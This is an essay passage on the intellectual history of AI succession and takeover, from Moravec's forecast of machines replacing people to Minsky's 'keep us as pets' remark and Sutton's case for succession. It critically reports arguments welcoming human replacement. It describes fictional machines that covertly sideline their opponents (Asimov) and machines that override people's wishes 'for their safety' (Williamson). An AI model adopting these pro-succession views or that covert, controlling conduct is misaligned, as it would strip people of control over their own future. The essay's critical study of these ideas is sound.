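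Negroponte saw that a machine that learned to please a bad architect would help him design bad buildings, and he didn't want it to become "the minion or bootlicker of bad design". He concluded that it probably had to evaluate, or at least observe, goals as well as results. Neither Licklider nor Engelbart had given the machine a say in the goals. Negroponte had a good reason to do so, since a colleague who agrees with everything is not much use. But the machine would need a standard for judging its owner's goals, and that standard would have to come from somewhere. When he wrote that the machine should be ethical, he referred readers to McCulloch, whose chess-playing robots learned good behaviour from opponents who could walk away, which the residents of a housing project usually can't do.

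Negroponte wrote about the machine becoming independent of the architect, not about it overtaking him. If a designer gives a machine step-by-step instructions, he said, the solution is the designer's. If the designer gives it instructions for finding a method, it is unclear whose solution it is. If the machine can find a way of finding a method, the solution is probably its own. Eventually, its creativity would be as separate from the designer's initiative as our own actions are from "the pedagogy of our grandparents". Negroponte called the partnership a dialogue between two intelligent systems, but he gave no reason why the machine should continue it after learning what it could.

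### When one side lacks nothing

The fig and the wasp stay together because neither can make up for what it lacks, whereas computers could be given abilities they lacked. Licklider's list of human contributions (hypotheses, remembered precedents, the handling of unlikely events, the filling of gaps in the program) was also a list of what programs could not yet do, and researchers at Carnegie, MIT and Stanford were working through it. Each success would remove one reason for the partnership. Even an equal partnership would be brief, because computers were improving every few years while human abilities stayed the same.

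Simon relied on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth dividing work with someone who is worse at all of it. This holds only if the two lose little time or effort in working together. Suppose a machine can finish a job alone in an hour, or in half an hour if a person answers one question, but the person takes until the next morning to answer. Leaving the person out is quicker. Licklider knew about the difference in speed, and he proposed that each computer serve many people at once, in "thinking centers" that he expected within 10 or 15 years. Sharing makes good use of an expensive computer, but it doesn't make the people any faster, and delay was the problem in the battle he described.

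The partnership could also end gradually. As programs improved, people would do less of the thinking and more of the odd jobs that nobody had yet automated. They would then be there to help the machine, an arrangement that Licklider had refused to call symbiosis. Each small step towards it could be an improvement, and the people involved might find it hard to say when they had stopped being partners.

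Choosing the goals differs from the other human tasks because people's claim to it doesn't depend on being good at it. A patient may decide against an operation even though the surgeon knows far more medicine, because the patient has to live with the result. On those grounds, people could keep choosing the goals however clever the machines became. The machine would then be a servant, though, and Wiener's doubt about whether people can say what they really want would fully apply. Licklider did not claim the choice for people by right, and his phrase about the early years suggests that he thought of it as one more job that machines might eventually take over.

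None of the four described what would come next. Licklider conceded that machines would dominate thinking, but he didn't say what they would think about, or how people would spend their time once the most exciting years in their history were over. Ashby hoped for a superhuman regulator but didn't explain how anyone would correct it if it regulated badly. Engelbart and Negroponte had no aftermath to describe, because in their accounts the collaboration goes on. Near the end of the period, the roboticist Hans Moravec did describe a partnership that gives way to replacement, and he was in favour of it.

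## Why did some researchers welcome machines as humanity's successors?

Hans Moravec was a graduate student in Stanford's AI laboratory when he wrote *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), which he revised in 1978. He expected the first settlements in space to be partnerships between people and machines. The machines would keep improving themselves until the people became "a parasitic drag" on them, and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes" would eventually inherit the universe. He wrote that this might not be as bad as it sounded.

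Moravec and the others who welcomed a successor mostly thought nobody could prevent one for long. They saw it as humanity's child or as the next step in evolution, much as Butler had, and some doubted that people deserved to remain dominant.

Researchers who welcomed machines as successors tended to treat three separate claims as one: that machines will replace people as the leading intelligence, that this will be good, and that it will be good for the people alive when it happens. Someone could expect machines to take over without being glad about it, or could think the change would be good in the long run but do nothing for the people who live through it.

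### A million times too slow

Moravec was trying to make a vehicle use a television camera to steer around obstacles. His program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed dozens of pictures to find out whether a change had helped. Many of his ideas for improving the program would have made it 10 or 100 times slower. He concluded that seeing, hearing and common sense were so hard to program largely because computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his supervisor, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" in all.

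Moravec based his figure of a million partly on eyesight. He estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of applying 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a picture of a million points every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so by his estimate it was 1.6 million times slower. He cut this figure to about 100,000 for vision alone, because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

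He also compared whole brains with whole computers, using a measure from information theory:

compute power = log₂N ÷ t

N is the number of equally likely states the device could move to next, and t is the time the move takes. Moravec assumed that a brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10's rate was about 8.5 million. The ratio is nearly five million, though he put it at about a million.

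This measure counts how many things a device might do next, useful or not. Forty billion electronic coins, each tossed a thousand times a second, would score as high as a brain. The comparison with eyesight is better evidence because the computer and the brain are doing the same kind of task, although it assumes that the rest of the visual system computes as intensively as the retina.

Moravec then estimated that matching a brain would take a billion dollars' worth of computers: a million small machines, each almost as powerful as a PDP-10 and costing about $1,000. Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, as computers went into cars and washing machines, and tenfold over the five after that. In ten years, a brain's worth of computing would therefore cost a million dollars. Fifteen years after that,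 he thought, it would cost as little as a pocket calculator. At the usual rate it would still cost $1,000, and a simple calculator cost $5, so he must have been counting on a faster fall, which he did expect robot labour to help bring about.

Moravec's weakest assumption was that the software would be ready at the same time as the hardware. He argued that big computers greatly help programmers, and that intelligence could not be very difficult to produce because evolution had produced it several times, in octopuses and birds as well as mammals. In a rewritten version, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he also used evolution to set a date. About 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, worms from simple vertebrates, and simple vertebrates from people. Technology had reached electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines"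 by 1980, so he concluded that truly smart ones should arrive by 2010, though different milestones would have given a different date.

In 2004 he said that his original estimate of ten years had assumed an effort the size of the Apollo programme, which never came. By the mid-1980s he had moved the date for a $10,000 machine with the power of a brain to 2020 or 2030. The later estimate looks far better than the first, and his argument about what happens next doesn't depend on the date.

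### The shrinking share of people

Moravec thought that machines no cleverer than people would still beat them in any competition. The machines would cost less to make and maintain, so the same resources would support more of them. They could work tirelessly, even in places where keeping a person alive is very expensive. Apollo had spent $40 billion putting people on the moon, while Viking had landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. A machine could be built to "live in free space and love it", whereas human colonists would need air, artificial gravity and decoration.

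In space, machines would turn lunar material into automatic factories, which would make more machines. Machines would also take over the engineering, so that each generation designed a better one. Moravec held that societies compete as organisms do, and that those that can keep growing fastest come to dominate. If having more machines per person makes a society grow faster, the societies with the fewest people per machine will win, and the ratio of people to machines will approach zero.

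People could become a tiny share of the total population even while their numbers grew. Suppose a human settlement and a machine settlement each began with 1,000 inhabitants, with the humans doubling every 25 years and the machines every 5. After a century there would be 16,000 people and about a billion machines. People would make up less than 0.002 percent of the total, although there would be sixteen times as many of them as before. In the rewrite, Moravec accepted that humans would not necessarily become fewer.

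Even if every step of the economic argument is right, it shows only that people would become a tiny minority. The danger comes when people and machines compete for the same sunlight and metal. After a second century at the same growth rate, the billion machines would be a million billion, and they would be short of room even in the solar system. Moravec also saw this danger, writing in 1978 that intelligent machines threaten human existence because they are "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche".

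He also responded to people who wanted to delay, arguing that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would fall to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners. If the whole human race stopped, which he called an "evil and unlikely miracle", he thought a virus, an asteroid or an invasion from the stars would eventually destroy it.

This leaves out the most obvious alternative, that rivals could agree to limit one technology and carry on with the rest. Such an agreement may be very hard to reach or enforce, but Moravec didn't argue that it was. The asteroid is a good reason to have advanced technology eventually, but it gives us little reason to hurry. If disasters big enough to end humanity happen once in a million years on average, waiting a century to find out how to make intelligent machines safe would add about a one in ten thousand chance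 of extinction. The capable machines needed to deflect an asteroid could also be servants as easily as successors.

### However benevolent

Samuel had argued that machines were safe because they had no will of their own, but Moravec thought machines' intentions would make little difference. "Regardless of how benevolent these machines are made," he wrote, people "will simply be outclassed". In 1978 he accepted that people design machines to be obedient, and wrote of semi-intelligent machines "slaving for our short term well being, and long term obsolescence".

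Being outclassed is not always bad. Parents outclass a toddler at nearly everything, and the toddler is much better off for it. If the machines were truly benevolent and powerful enough, they could leave people plenty of freedom, and their greater intelligence might not matter much.

Moravec's remark is alarming because machine societies would compete. Suppose there are ten, and nine of them limit their growth to leave space for people. The tenth doesn't, so it grows faster and eventually owns nearly everything. On this account, the makers choose the machines' first goals, but competition determines which goals survive in the long run, and the goal of looking after people would last only where it didn't slow a society's growth.

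This explanation of where a superhuman machine's goals come from is original and more worrying than Samuel's, but it isn't conclusive. The nine kind societies could join forces while they were still stronger than the tenth and make it obey rules, as states do with people who would profit from robbery. Moravec did not discuss whether machines might have governments, and his forecast depends heavily on the assumption that competition would go on without limits.

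### From "probably should" to "will certainly"

Moravec's main comfort was that the machines would preserve what humanity valued. In the earlier essay, he wrote that the machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should" keep everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes. If a suitable occasion arose, it could use these records to bring people, or even a whole community, back to life.

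The "can" was already optimistic, since nobody knew how to record a mind, and people who died before someone found out would leave nothing to bring back. Moravec's reasons for the "should" were practical. He thought a larger and more diverse culture would deal better with unexpected dangers, and that genes and ideas from the past might be useful.

If machines valued humanity only for its usefulness, they would have a reason to preserve information about people but not to keep anyone alive. A botanist can preserve a rare wheat in a freezer for a hundred years without planting it, and machines could store humanity in the same way. They would also have no such reason to preserve things they didn't find useful. People value their grandmothers' graves, for example, but it is hard to see how the graves would help with an asteroid.

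In the rewrite, the machine civilization "will certainly take along everything we consider important". Moravec gave no new argument for the change. A machine society might not notice that preserving people was in its interest, or might have goals that the records did nothing to serve. His own economic theory also gives reason for doubt, since it holds that societies that use resources unnecessarily lose to societies that don't. Competition might not eliminate stored information, which takes few resources to keep, but he had said that a living human community, with its air, gravity and decorations, would need too many to compete. His promise is therefore most believable for stored records, the form of preservation worth least to the people concerned.

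People could try to ensure that machines able to keep humanity alive and well would actually do so, by giving them that goal. Moravec did not suggest this. It would have been natural for someone in his position to work on it, but his argument about benevolence implied that the attempt would fail.

Moravec also offered the comfort that parents have. Everybody dies anyway, he wrote, and can hope to live on only through children and culture, so "shouldn't we be happy" to see that culture become as capable as possible? The appeal of this argument depends on what the machines inherit. Children usually take on some of their parents' affections and jokes as well as their skills, but the abilities Moravec described in the machines are mostly in engineering and expansion. Few parents would be proud of a very capable civilization that kept the physics but lost all interest in friendship.

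The argument from mortality also generalizes too quickly from individuals to everyone. People who know they will die often care more about whether others will be there afterwards. And Moravec was writing about the near future. On the dates in his earlier essay, a reader who was thirty in 1976 would be about fifty-five when pocket calculators could outthink people. The essay had very little to offer that reader except one suggestion.

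### The patient with the button

Moravec suggested moving the mind into a machine for "the egomaniacs among us", who would like to survive in person. He thought people were falling behind because biology changes them more slowly than culture and technology change machines. He dismissed genetic engineering as building robots out of protein, which he considered a poor material for most of the universe, and preferred to use a machine instead.

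He described the operation from the patient's point of view. You lie awake with your skull open, next to a computer that has no program to run. A surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that imitates it, and connects the program to the same signals the clump receives. It then inserts tiny relays and hands you a button. When you press it, the program replaces the clump. You press and release it a few times, and if you notice no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and goes on to the next clump. By the end your mind is in the computer, and you haven't lost your train of thought.

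After that, in Moravec's account, you could turn a control from "slow" to "fast" and think a thousand times faster. You could store a copy of yourself in case of accidents, or travel to the moon by radio. You could share memories with other people, and Moravec hoped dolphins, elephants and giant squid would eventually join in. The whole universe might end up as one thinking entity.

Nobody could do any part of this operation in 1976, and it would have been slow. Forty billion neurons make 400 million clumps, which would take nearly thirteen years at one second each. A quick surgeon could work on thousands of clumps at once, but then you couldn't check each one with the button.

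Pressing the button can't establish whether your consciousness survives the operation. If the program sends exactly the signals that the clump would have sent, the rest of your brain will carry on as before and you will report that you feel fine. You would say the same if the operation were gradually destroying your consciousness, because those signals produce the report. Anyone who thinks that a mind is simply a pattern of activity, as Moravec evidently did, will say that there is nothing beyond that pattern to destroy.

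The gradual operation is attractive because there is only ever one of you, but a copy stored on tape can start running while you are still alive. Moravec noticed that this would produce two people with different memories, and it didn't trouble him. Someone about to die in an accident may take less comfort from knowing that another person with the same early memories will live on.

The plan has a more serious weakness as an answer to succession, which Moravec himself pointed out. Purpose-built minds would overtake a human mind even if it ran quickly. To keep up, people would have to replace their own skills and memories with better ones from others, and he thought the incentive to do so would usually be overwhelming. He predicted "a gradual erosion of individuality", and in 1978 wrote that the concept of "you" would become fuzzy. People who had the operation to remain themselves would therefore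 still be replaced, one piece at a time, which makes it an odd thing to offer them. The change might be pleasant, though, since people also change a great deal between the ages of ten and seventy and mostly don't regard it as dying.

The plan needs a surgeon that can understand and copy a living brain, so very capable machines would have to exist before the first transfer. Unless transfers were cheap and quick, most people would still have biological bodies when they met their successors.

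### The next step in evolution

Several people outside the AI laboratories gave similar accounts. Robert Jastrow, an astronomer who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, forecast in his 1978 Time essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* that in about fifteen years people would see the computer as "an emergent form of life". He noted that computing power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, while the human brain had not grown in 100,000 years. He expected machines to begin to match the brain in the 1990s.

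He answered the objection that computers have no drives by saying that people could program drives in whenever they were useful. He cited Samuel's checkers program, which he said had learned quickly once Samuel "programmed in the will to win" by making it look further ahead when it was losing. Samuel himself, however, insisted that machines have no will.

Jastrow's essay, like Licklider's paper, describes a temporary partnership between people and computers. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, had pictured the two as species that depend on each other. People would supply electricity and spare parts, and computers would take care of society's needs. Jastrow described this approvingly but added that the partnership "will not last very long". He expected a new species to arise out of humanity, and wrote that only "a carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would assume it must be made of flesh.

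He then estimated from the history of life that the new species would take about a million years to evolve. But he had just explained that computers were improving at a speed with no parallel in biology, so the history of life was the wrong guide to how long they would take. With a million years to wait, his readers had no personal reason to worry, and he could advise them not to be disappointed if the first messages from the stars came from something like the robot R2-D2.

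A reviewer in The New York Review of Books attacked a book in which Jastrow presented the whole history of life as progress towards bigger brains, completed by the move from carbon to silicon. The reviewer thought this expressed Jastrow's hopes and theology and had little to do with biology as biologists understand it. The criticism weakens the argument that succession is good because evolution was heading there. Evolution has no destination, and bacteria have thrived without brains. The criticism applies less to Moravec, who used the evolution of intelligence mainly as evidence that intelligence is not too hard to build. But he too slid from saying that the fastest-growing society will dominate to saying that people should be glad when it does.

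Others drew a grim conclusion from the same biology. In *Xenology* (1979), a study of possible life on other worlds, Robert Freitas quoted James Wesley's prediction that machines are subject to the same laws of evolution as other life, compete with it, and "will make carbon-based life extinct". Freitas thought this might prove "chillingly accurate". Wesley and Moravec agreed that machines would compete with humans and win, but Moravec regarded the machines as family.

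Freitas also drew a distinction, which the more cheerful writers missed, between what he called directed and participative evolution. In directed evolution, living beings design each improvement in their machines. In participative evolution, they have handed over their "executive functions" to an artificial mind, which directs further improvements. He guessed that participative evolution would be about a hundred times faster. On this description, succession begins when living beings give up control, which they might decide not to do.

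### A smaller population and a kindly extinction

Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway were just as confident about thinking machines in their 1966 book *Intelligence in the Universe*. They asserted "without reservation" that a general-purpose computer can think in every sense of the word, provided that the definition of thinking is explicit. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted them in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968) and called this proviso the joker. An explicit definition that limits thinking to living brains, for example, would exclude computers.

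Clarke agreed with the general conclusion, though, and wrote that science had brought man to the point where "he may create his own successor". He also quoted Minsky's remark that people might not be able to keep control of superior machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke found that phrase ominous and complained that studies of the social effects of computers had hardly addressed it.

He tried to face it by asking how many people there should be in a world run by machines. Zero was one possible answer, though he thought it far from trivial "from our self-centered viewpoint". He couldn't see why such a world would need more than a million people, though over three billion were alive at the time. They would be rare, mostly nomadic animals on a planet that had largely returned to wilderness. He hoped the machines would not reduce the population by ordering euthanasia for everyone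 with an IQ below 150.

The population could shrink without anyone dying early. If every generation were half the size of the one before, three billion people would become a million in about twelve generations, or some three hundred years. Whether this would wrong anyone depends a good deal on who decides. If machines limited births, couples who wanted three children would lose a great deal, though couples who preferred one would lose nothing. Clarke's question about the best number of people also needs to specify whom it is best for, since the machines and the people might give very different answers.

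Isaac Asimov went further in an essay probably written in the late 1960s or the 1970s, which Hayadan's *The computer and the brain according to Asimov* prints in translation. He argued that genius is only a certain arrangement of atoms in a brain, so a sufficiently complicated arrangement in a computer could have it too. To people who said that computers do only what they are programmed to do, he replied that brains do only what their genes program them to do, and that either program can include the ability to learn. He saw no reason to stop once a computer was as intelligent as a person.

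He thought such computers might take humanity's place, and that they might be as kind as they were intelligent. They would let people die out by themselves rather than destroy them, perhaps keeping a few as pets. He suggested that it might be time for people to go, given what they were doing to each other and to other living things. He thought the real danger might be that the computers would arrive too late to replace them.

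This position is surprising from Asimov, whose fictional robots may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot that watched humanity die out would break that law. Asimov gave no reason for linking kindness with intelligence, and his own complaint about people is evidence against the link, since they are the most intelligent animals on earth and he thought they were treating it terribly. The complaint is also a poor reason for replacing everyone. Most people had not started any wars, and anyone who objects to cruelty can try to reduce it without replacing humanity. Asimov later changed his mind, and in an essay on personal computers he expected people and computers to achieve more by working together.

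Edward Fredkin was gentler about human failings. Kurzweil (2001) quotes him in *Turing's Prophecy* as saying, "Humans are okay. I'm glad to be one." Fredkin said it didn't make him feel bad that machines already dig ditches better than people or that a crane can lift more. He found the idea that people have to be "the best in the universe" far-fetched.

Simon had said much the same about horses. But people can accept that they will rank below machines in intelligence without accepting a smaller share of the earth or a future without people in it.

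### Sutton's case for succession

The best-known defender of succession among AI researchers today is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. In *The future of AI*, a talk summary, Sutton describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concludes that people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He also discussed succession in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and thinks the result will be an "unalloyed good" for the world.

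Sutton's argument has the same gap as Moravec's. If something is inevitable, people have a reason to prepare for it, but not to be proud of it. Sutton also doesn't treat everything about the future as settled, since in the same summary he urges people to avoid centralized control based on fear and to seek decentralized cooperation. If such choices can affect how AI develops, people can also ask which kinds of successor, if any, would be worth having.

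Sutton also makes a separate moral argument. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he would treat some AI systems, though not self-driving cars, as citizens rather than tools, and that he considers it unethical to treat powerful ones as slaves. This argument has force if the systems have interests that people can violate. McCarthy wanted to avoid the problem by never building such machines. Even if some machines deserve to be citizens, it doesn't follow that they should inherit everything, because citizens normally share a country under laws that protect the weaker from the stronger.

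Opponents of succession mostly dispute that the successors would be good ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They agree with Moravec that people could not compete with such machines, but disagree with him that the makers could give them goals that people would recognize as worth passing on. If they are right, calling the machines our children is no comfort. Other opponents simply want humanity to continue, and don't think that a cleverer replacement, however admirable, would make up for the loss of the people they know.

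## What did it mean to say that machines might keep people as pets?

Keeping people as pets meant that superhuman machines might take over without replacing them. People would go on living, fed and housed, under owners cleverer than themselves. The best-known version of this idea came from Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. *Shaky, the first electronic person*, journalist Brad Darrach's article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Minsky as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

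Researchers complained bitterly about the article. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, reports that Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project, called many of the article's quotations imaginary or out of context, and that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. The denials Muehlhauser describes in detail concern a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, not the remark about pets.

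The wording may therefore be partly Darrach's. But Minsky had thought about the subject, since Arthur C. Clarke had quoted him two years earlier as being unsure whether people could keep control of machines smarter than themselves.

### What came just before the line

Darrach leads up to the remark by describing how people would give up decisions a few at a time. Doctors were already beginning to rely on computers for diagnosis. Economic planners, unable to cope with the economy's complexity, would gradually let computers run it, and the Defense Department would let computers plan strategy because they reacted faster. Minsky said that switching off a system that ran a country's economy or defense would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind, and would have the United States at their mercy if it switched its system off.

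Once the computers got control, Minsky went on, people might never get it back and "would survive at their sufferance". The sentence about pets comes next, so it describes one of the better outcomes of a permanent defeat, in which people need the machines' permission to live and luck to live comfortably. Minsky wasn't recommending this. According to Darrach, he and Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything society needed to survive.

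*Life* printed the sentence a second time in large type, near a photograph of the robot and one of its makers facing each other. This made the context easy to miss, and without it the sentence sounds like a joke about being spoiled.

### Asimov, Brautigan, Clarke and Shannon

Unlike most AI researchers, Minsky described machines as keepers of people. The fuller descriptions came from two science-fiction writers and a poet, none of whom worked on AI.

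In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", four giant computers, the Machines, run the world's economy. War and hunger have ended, but small things are going wrong, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. The head of the world government suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines have allowed for this. They have concluded that humanity would come to harm without them, so they are reducing their opponents' influence as gently as they can. They don't tell anyone, because knowing would hurt people's pride.

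The head of government protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because people were always at the mercy of economic forces and wars they did not understand. That fairly describes much of history, but droughts did not stop people from learning to build reservoirs, whereas the Machines quietly remove anyone who tries to change how things are run.

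Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" dates from 1967, when he was poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology. He imagines a meadow where mammals and computers live in harmony and a forest where deer stroll past computers as calmly as if they were flowers. People no longer have to work and have returned to nature to join the other animals. The machines watch over them all, though Brautigan doesn't explain why they would. The speaker repeatedly interrupts to beg for this to happen soon, and readers disagree about whether Brautigan was in earnest or mocking the idea.

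Clarke gave his machines more independent lives. His 1968 essay in Playboy imagines a million or so people wandering a planet that has gone back to wilderness, while a machine civilization somewhere under the sea or in orbit is "going its own unfathomable way". The two societies would have frequent but light contact and nothing to fight about. People could consult everything the machines knew, though they wouldn't understand much of it, and would still play chess among themselves after the best players were all electronic.

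Clarke based his figure of a million on a remark by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who had told him there was no point in the world having more people than one could get to know in a lifetime. Clarke put that number at 10,000 to 100,000, then raised it to a million to allow generously for duplication and special talents. This is a strange way to decide how many people should exist, since hardly anyone lives so that someone else can get to know them.

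Clarke thought the arrangement could be stable for many centuries, and compared it to the position of the Amish of Pennsylvania, a farming community that rejects much of the modern world but prospers inside it. This comparison is more useful than the one with pets, because the Amish run their own lives. But they can do so because the larger society is also bound by its laws. In 1972, for example, the United States Supreme Court ruled in favour of Amish parents whom Wisconsin had prosecuted for keeping their children out of high school. Clarke did not say how people could bring a legal complaint against the machines.

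He ended with a very short story by Fredric Brown. Someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer first makes sure that people no longer control its power supply, and then answers, "Now there is." In his 1951 broadcast, Turing had relied on people's control of the power switch to keep machines subservient.

Claude Shannon, an AI researcher who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, made his comparison of people to dogs after the period. Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, dates it to 1987. In the popular version, given in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, he predicts that people will be to robots what dogs are to humans and adds, "I'm rooting for the machines." The passage of the interview reproduced in *Claude Elwood Shannon* is milder. Asked whether robots would ever be complex enough to be people's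 friends, Shannon said he thought so and could see machines getting better than people, then made the comparison with dogs. In that passage, the remark about rooting for the machines doesn't follow the comparison.

Shannon apparently did not think that keeping people as pets would amount to a takeover by machines. Muehlhauser reports that in the early 1960s Shannon said the problem of machines taking over was a long way off, if people ever had to face it at all. In 1989, when Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* was in preparation, he still doubted that machines would take over. He may have thought that owning dogs does not mean people have taken over from them, or he may not have thought the comparison through.

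### How owners treat pets

A well-kept dog has a good life in many ways, with food, company, veterinary care and safety from predators. But its owner decides whether it goes outside, whether and with which mate it breeds, and when to have it put down. Buyers like flat-faced pugs, so breeders have made the faces so flat that many pugs struggle to breathe. Owners neuter their pets for convenience and to prevent unwanted litters, yet in the 1970s American shelters still killed more than ten million unwanted dogs and cats a year.

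If machines kept people on those terms, they could make every decision wisely and still take away most of what adults value in being adults. People who had never known anything else quite possibly wouldn't resent this, just as dogs don't seem to. But dogs are content partly because people spent thousands of years breeding wolves into animals that enjoy living with them. Machines could breed people for the same quality, and their happiness would not show that their ancestors had been wrong to object.

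Pets are also luckier than most animals. The world's farms hold more than twenty billion chickens at any moment, and its homes hold perhaps a billion dogs and cats. A chicken raised for meat commonly lives about six weeks. Wolves are so closely related to dogs that the two can interbreed, but people wiped out wolves across most of the United States. Clarke recognized this side of the comparison. I. J. Good had written that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke answered that people might now be the "other animals", and told his readers to look at what had happened to those animals.

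If people's treatment of animals is a guide to how machines would treat people, people would probably fare much worse than pets. Anyone who expects machines to keep people as pets needs a reason to think that machines would want pets.

### What a machine would want with a pet

People first kept many animals because the animals were useful. Dogs guarded the camp and helped with the hunt, and cats killed the mice in the grain. Superhuman machines with suitable bodies would not need such help from people. Moravec's practical reasons for preserving humanity would more easily justify keeping records of people than keeping the people themselves.

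Most owners now keep pets for company. They enjoy the animal's affection and find large eyes and clumsy movements appealing, probably because human babies have them and parents who found them appealing raised more children. A machine has no such evolutionary history. It might enjoy human company if somebody designed it to, or if its training happened to have that effect, but it would not necessarily do so just because it was intelligent.

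Curiosity would be a more likely motive for a very intelligent machine, since learning about the world helps with almost any goal. But curiosity leads people to keep animals in laboratories as well as in zoos, and a machine studying how human societies collapse might have to cause some of those collapses.

Elon Musk said on a podcast that people may end up as a "tribe of chimpanzees" beside digital intelligence, according to *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He said they would still be civilization's most reliable safety net, because they have proved that they can survive on earth and superintelligence has not. This is a reason to keep people alive while the machines might still break down. The reason would weaken as the machines became more reliable, and it requires only enough people to start again.

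On the same podcast, Musk guessed that aliens ignore humanity as sailors might ignore an island of chimpanzees. He had also recently repeated an old prediction that people would become like pet Labradors. Unlike pets, the chimpanzees have nobody to feed them or take them to the vet, and they could lose their island if somebody wanted it.

### Does greater intelligence bring greater kindness?

Many of the pleasant pictures seem to assume that a cleverer being would be a kinder one. Asimov hoped that machines might be as kind as they were intelligent. Clarke gave an argument for the assumption when discussing aliens, in remarks collected in Testerman Sci-Fi Site's *Part 4 of Arthur C. Clarke Quotes*. He said that very high intelligence would be accompanied by higher moral values, because intelligence without them is self-destructive. On this argument, a species clever enough to build terrible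 weapons but too vicious to restrain itself would not survive long enough to visit other worlds.

If Clarke was right, the surviving species would be good at keeping peace among themselves, but they might still treat everyone else as they liked. People have avoided nuclear war since 1945 while spreading factory farming around the world. Machines could likewise cooperate perfectly with each other and have no concern for people.

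A better argument comes from history. As people learned and argued more, many came to oppose slavery and cruelty to animals. Reasoning surely contributed, because it is hard to explain why pain should matter less when a foreigner feels it. But these people already cared about their own pain and their families', and they came to see through argument that they were being inconsistent. A machine that cared about nobody's pain would have no inconsistency to correct. The philosopher David Hume held in the eighteenth century that reason can tell us how to get what we want but can't by itself make us want anything.

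Some philosophers disagree with Hume and think that a sufficiently rational mind would discover that cruelty is wrong and therefore avoid it. If they are right, a machine's intelligence would give people some protection. But the discovery would have to change what the machine did, and people often don't act on their moral beliefs. For example, many people who believe factory farming is wrong still eat meat.

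A more modest claim is that very powerful machines could be kind to people while giving up very little. Only about one part in two billion of the sun's light falls on the earth, so machines that had spread through the solar system could leave people the whole planet and its sunlight with almost no loss to themselves. Even a slight concern for people might then be enough. This seems to me the most reasonable ground for hope in the keeper pictures, although a slight concern is easily outweighed. Most people would rather orangutans didn't die out, yet many of them buy palm oil from plantations that replace the forest where orangutans live. The argument also assumes that the machines would have some concern for people, and being intelligent wouldn't give them that concern.

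McCulloch had tried to explain how machines might acquire concern for others by dealing with partners who could walk away. A pet can't.

### When the care is the harm

Even a machine that truly tried to look after people could be a disaster for them. Jack Williamson, another science-fiction writer, imagined such machines in "With Folded Hands" (July 1947). Small black robots arrive in an American town and offer their services free. An inventor on a distant planet built them after a terrible war and gave them one rule, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm.

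The robots cook, clean and build beautiful houses. They stop people from driving, because cars crash, and they take away kitchen knives and carpentry tools. They consider most sports and scientific research too dangerous. A little girl loses interest in learning the violin because the robots play it better than she ever could. When people are miserable, the robots give them drugs or operate on their brains. The inventor tries to destroy the computer that controls the robots and fails. The robots then remove the part of his mind that was troubling him, and he wakes up cheerful. The story's main character, who has watched all this, hastily assures a robot that he is perfectly happy and sits down with folded hands, because there is nothing left for him to do.

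Williamson's robots have no ambition or ill will, so they would be a threat even if Samuel were right that machines have no will of their own. Their inventor chose their goal, and it sounds like a good one, but he left out everything people want besides safety, much as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory left out everything besides bottles. Someone who keeps a cat indoors also puts its safety ahead of the other things it wants. That may be right for a cat, since indoor cats generally live longer.

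The story also shows why people's happiness is a poor test of their keeper. Asimov's Machines hide their power so as not to hurt people's feelings, and Williamson's robots change the people who are unhappy. In both cases, a survey would find nearly everyone satisfied.

### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed a different kind of keeper, an AI with "maternal instincts". Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα»* (2026) reports that he suggested this at the 2025 Ai4 conference, where he said he doubted technology companies could keep people "dominant" over AI systems. He made the same case again in October 2026 at a science festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes the choice as one between an obedient assistant and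 something like a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby.

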